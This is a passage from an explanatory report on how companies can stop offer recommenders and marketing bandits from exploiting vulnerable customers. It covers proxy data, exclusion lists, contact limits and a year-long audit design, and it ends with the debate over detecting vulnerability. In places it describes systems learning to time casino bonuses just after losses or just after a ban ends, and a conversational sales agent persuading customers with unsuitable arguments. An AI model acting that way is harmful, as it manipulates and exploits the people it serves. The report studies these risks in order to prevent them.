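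The participants shopped for products using requirements the researchers had given them, and they learned the outcome within the same session. A simulation would be much harder to build for an insurance policy whose exclusions matter years later. The experiment also didn't measure whether a seller would earn more or less from the better chatbot.

Some companies have gained by optimising for a less immediate reward. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube started to count watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. But a reward that accounts for customers' regret is most likely to be profitable where customers notice their mistakes and leave, and most likely to cost the company money where they don't, as with forgotten subscriptions.

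### Removing data from the profile

A company can also forbid the system to use certain facts, such as age or debt, but other facts can stand in for them, as frequent balance checks did for a shortage of money. Suppose 10% of customers are in debt, and the company deletes the field that records this but keeps ten ordinary features, such as shopping late at night. Each feature applies to 45% of customers in debt and 30% of the rest. Any one of them is weak evidence of debt. But if the features are unrelated to one another apart from their link to debt, about 7% of customers have at least six of them, and 38% of those customers are in debt.

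Removing the proxies as well can discard a lot of data. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* reports an experiment on a standard dataset that removed every feature whose correlation with a sensitive fact was above a limit. A limit of 10% removed 3 of the 14 features, and a limit of 5% removed 6. In the example above, each feature's correlation with debt is just under 10%, so the 10% limit would keep all ten.

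Deleting the sensitive fact often makes bias undetectable and sometimes increases it, as Ascarza and Israeli (2022) point out in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*. Their method instead uses the sensitive fact during training to find differences in customers' predicted behaviour that are unrelated to it. The system then targets people only by those differences, so that each group gets a balanced share of the offers. They tested the method in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants.

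Like the fairness rules at Lyft, making an offer equally often to different groups does little to protect customers if the offer is bad. If a lender offers a ruinous loan equally often to people with and without savings, those without savings will probably suffer more.

The choice of sensitive facts also matters. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) applies another method to a bank's marketing data. It treats age and postcode as sensitive, and includes postcode because it often reveals race. The method leaves two of the 12 variables for targeting, income and average credit card spending. This may well reduce discrimination by age or race, but a lender could use the same two variables to find people who are short of money.

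*Ethical Bandits* argues that banning sensitive data outright can lead marketing bandits to treat minority customers unfairly. For example, a bandit that can't tell older customers from younger ones may send everyone the plan that the younger majority prefers.

### Restricting the offers

A company can restrict what the system may offer. A suitability check removes products that don't fit the customer, such as repair insurance for someone who already has it. The check works well when the company has the relevant facts and the answer is clear. It is much harder to judge whether a newspaper subscription suits someone.

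An exclusion list blocks certain offers to people who show signs of trouble. In the earlier bank example, 100 of every 1,000 customers were desperately short of money. If the bank stopped offering loans to everyone who checks their balance more than five times a day, it would exclude 60 of those 100 but still offer loans to the other 40. It would also exclude 90 customers who were not short of money. A stricter test would exclude fewer people by mistake but miss more of those in trouble, as when Sky Betting's loss triggers failed to flag RTM.

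A company may lose little by limiting how often it contacts each customer, since Ebbes and colleagues found that customers respond less after each contact and recover slowly. But such a limit doesn't control when the company contacts them. If a casino may send only one bonus a week, its system can learn to send it in the hour after a heavy loss. If the casino forbids bonuses for 24 hours after a loss, the system may learn to send them in the hour after the ban ends.

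A cooling-off period gives customers time to reconsider. A delay before a loan starts can help someone who applied in a panic, even if they do nothing. But it can also leave someone with an overdraft fee that the loan would have prevented. A right to cancel within 14 days avoids the delay, but it helps only people who notice their mistake and act on it.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by giving everybody safer terms. A newspaper that reminds all its subscribers before each renewal, or ends subscriptions that nobody has used for six months, doesn't need to predict who is forgetful. It loses some revenue from subscribers who would have forgotten to cancel, and a few people will have to subscribe again.

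Strict limits can also drive customers elsewhere. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, warns that overly intrusive rules on addictive design could push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services. This is a bigger concern for gambling and loans than for newspapers, because a gambler who no longer gets bonuses from a licensed casino may switch to an unlicensed one.

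### An audit that follows customers for a year

None of these measures shows by itself whether customers are better off. To find out, a bank could audit its offer recommender as follows:

1. Assign customers at random for a year. The recommender chooses offers for 90% of them, 5% get the same standard offer, and 5% get no offer. The same suitability checks apply to everyone.
2. Before starting, write down which outcomes and groups to compare, and which results would make the bank stop or change the system.
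3. Record fees, missed payments, refunds, complaints and use for everyone assigned, including people who refuse the offer or leave the bank.
4. After three and twelve months, ask a random sample of buyers whether they would make the same purchase again.
5. Compare the recommender with the standard offer separately for each group likely to be vulnerable, such as people with recent missed payments.

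The standard offer is there to separate the effect of targeting from the effect of selling loans at all. Suppose the audit finds this:

| Customers | Offer | Purchases per 1,000 customers | Regretted purchases per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of money | Standard | 50 | 15 |
| Short of money | Recommender's choice | 110 | 66 |
| Everyone else | Standard | 50 | 10 |
| Everyone else | Recommender's choice | 70 | 14 |

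If 10% of customers are short of money, the recommender raises the regretted share of all purchases from 21% to 26%, which a manager might accept. But among customers short of money, the share doubles from 30% to 60%. The bank should also look at regretted purchases per 1,000 customers (last column), because the two kinds of offer attract different buyers. Among customers short of money, that number more than quadruples.

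Such an audit needs roughly 250,000 customers for the group with the standard offer to include about 1,300 people short of money. The bank needs that many to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 25 regretted purchases per 1,000, and it needs more customers if it relies on a survey that many people don't answer. If the recommender earns 5% more per customer than the standard offer, giving 5% of customers the standard offer lowers profit by about 0.25%.

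The audit has to last for months because the early effects of a change can be the opposite of its long-term effects. Cunningham and colleagues describe two examples. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a holdout group after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after one month but less active after two years. Yet platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks.

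The survey should ask about the particular purchase, because Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking seldom affect general satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

If a conversational agent makes the offers, the bank should also test what the agent tells customers, since the agent can promote a suitable product with unsuitable arguments. The bank can run these tests with paired messages, as Jiang and colleagues did.

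The bank may not think of every vulnerable group in advance. It can look for others by applying the uplift methods described earlier to regret instead of sales. But the result describes the customers who are easiest to exploit, so the bank must keep it away from the people and software that choose offers.

### Does a company have to know who is vulnerable?

This danger is part of a wider dispute over whether companies should try to detect vulnerability at all. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) argues that a broad legal duty to protect vulnerable people would harm their privacy. People's health and finances change, and some advertisements are a problem only for people with an addiction. A company might therefore keep collecting data about customers' health, money and psychological traits to work out who is vulnerable and when. It might also avoid technologies that hide this information,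 because it would need it to check that it hadn't exploited anyone. CIPL would rather have the law define and forbid unfair practices, including personalisation that deceives people or deliberately bypasses their intentions.

*Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, reports that many participants at the association's September roundtable in Brussels had similar concerns. But Domínguez de Olazábal points out that companies already observe people's behaviour and infer their weaknesses.

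CIPL's argument is strong when protecting customers would require new data, for example about their mental health, but weaker when the company already uses the data to sell. If a bank's system targets people who frequently check their balance, the bank can find out how those people fare without collecting new data. But if it adds the label "short of money" to their profiles, it creates a new record that may be wrong, may leak and may help the marketing team sell more loans.

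Avoiding sensitive data altogether can also make bias harder to detect. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) warns that the ability to detect bias in algorithms may depend on the outcome of debates about collecting such data. In simulations and a case study with social media data, *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* found that correcting for bias using reasonably accurate guesses of people's sensitive attributes produced fairer models than not correcting for it.

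An audit needs only group averages, so it can tolerate more errors than an exclusion list. Suppose the bank can't identify people short of money and uses frequent balance checks as a proxy, which is right 40% of the time. With the figures from the audit above, regretted purchases in this group would rise from 12 per 1,000 with the standard offer to about 35 with the recommender. The increase understates the harm to people who really are short of money, but it is still a clear warning. The bank could also ask a few thousand volunteers about their finances, which would avoid guessing about anyone else's, though people in financial trouble may be less willing to take part.

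BEUC wants companies to personalise offers only for customers who opt in. This rule would protect people without requiring companies to find out who is vulnerable. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often don't use the controls that platforms give them. An off switch would therefore protect few customers, whereas BEUC's rule would protect many more. Those customers would also miss useful offers, however.

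This kind of default has some public support. In the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, 58% of respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. But these respondents already wanted new rules, and the question was not about product offers. The Commission considered but rejected switching the features off for everyone, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

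BEUC's rule also leaves two large gaps. First, a company can exploit people without personalisation by giving everyone the same bad contract, as the simulated newspaper that maximised revenue nearly did. Second, some of the people most at risk will turn personalisation on. RTM wanted Sky Betting's offers and might have asked for them. Such people would still need the ban that BEUC separately proposes on personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities.

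For most products, safer terms for everyone and audits based on group averages seem better than trying to label each vulnerable customer. But with gambling and expensive loans, a single customer can lose so much that it is worth checking the data the company already holds for signs of trouble. Even then, the offer recommender needs only an instruction to withhold the offer, without the reason for it.
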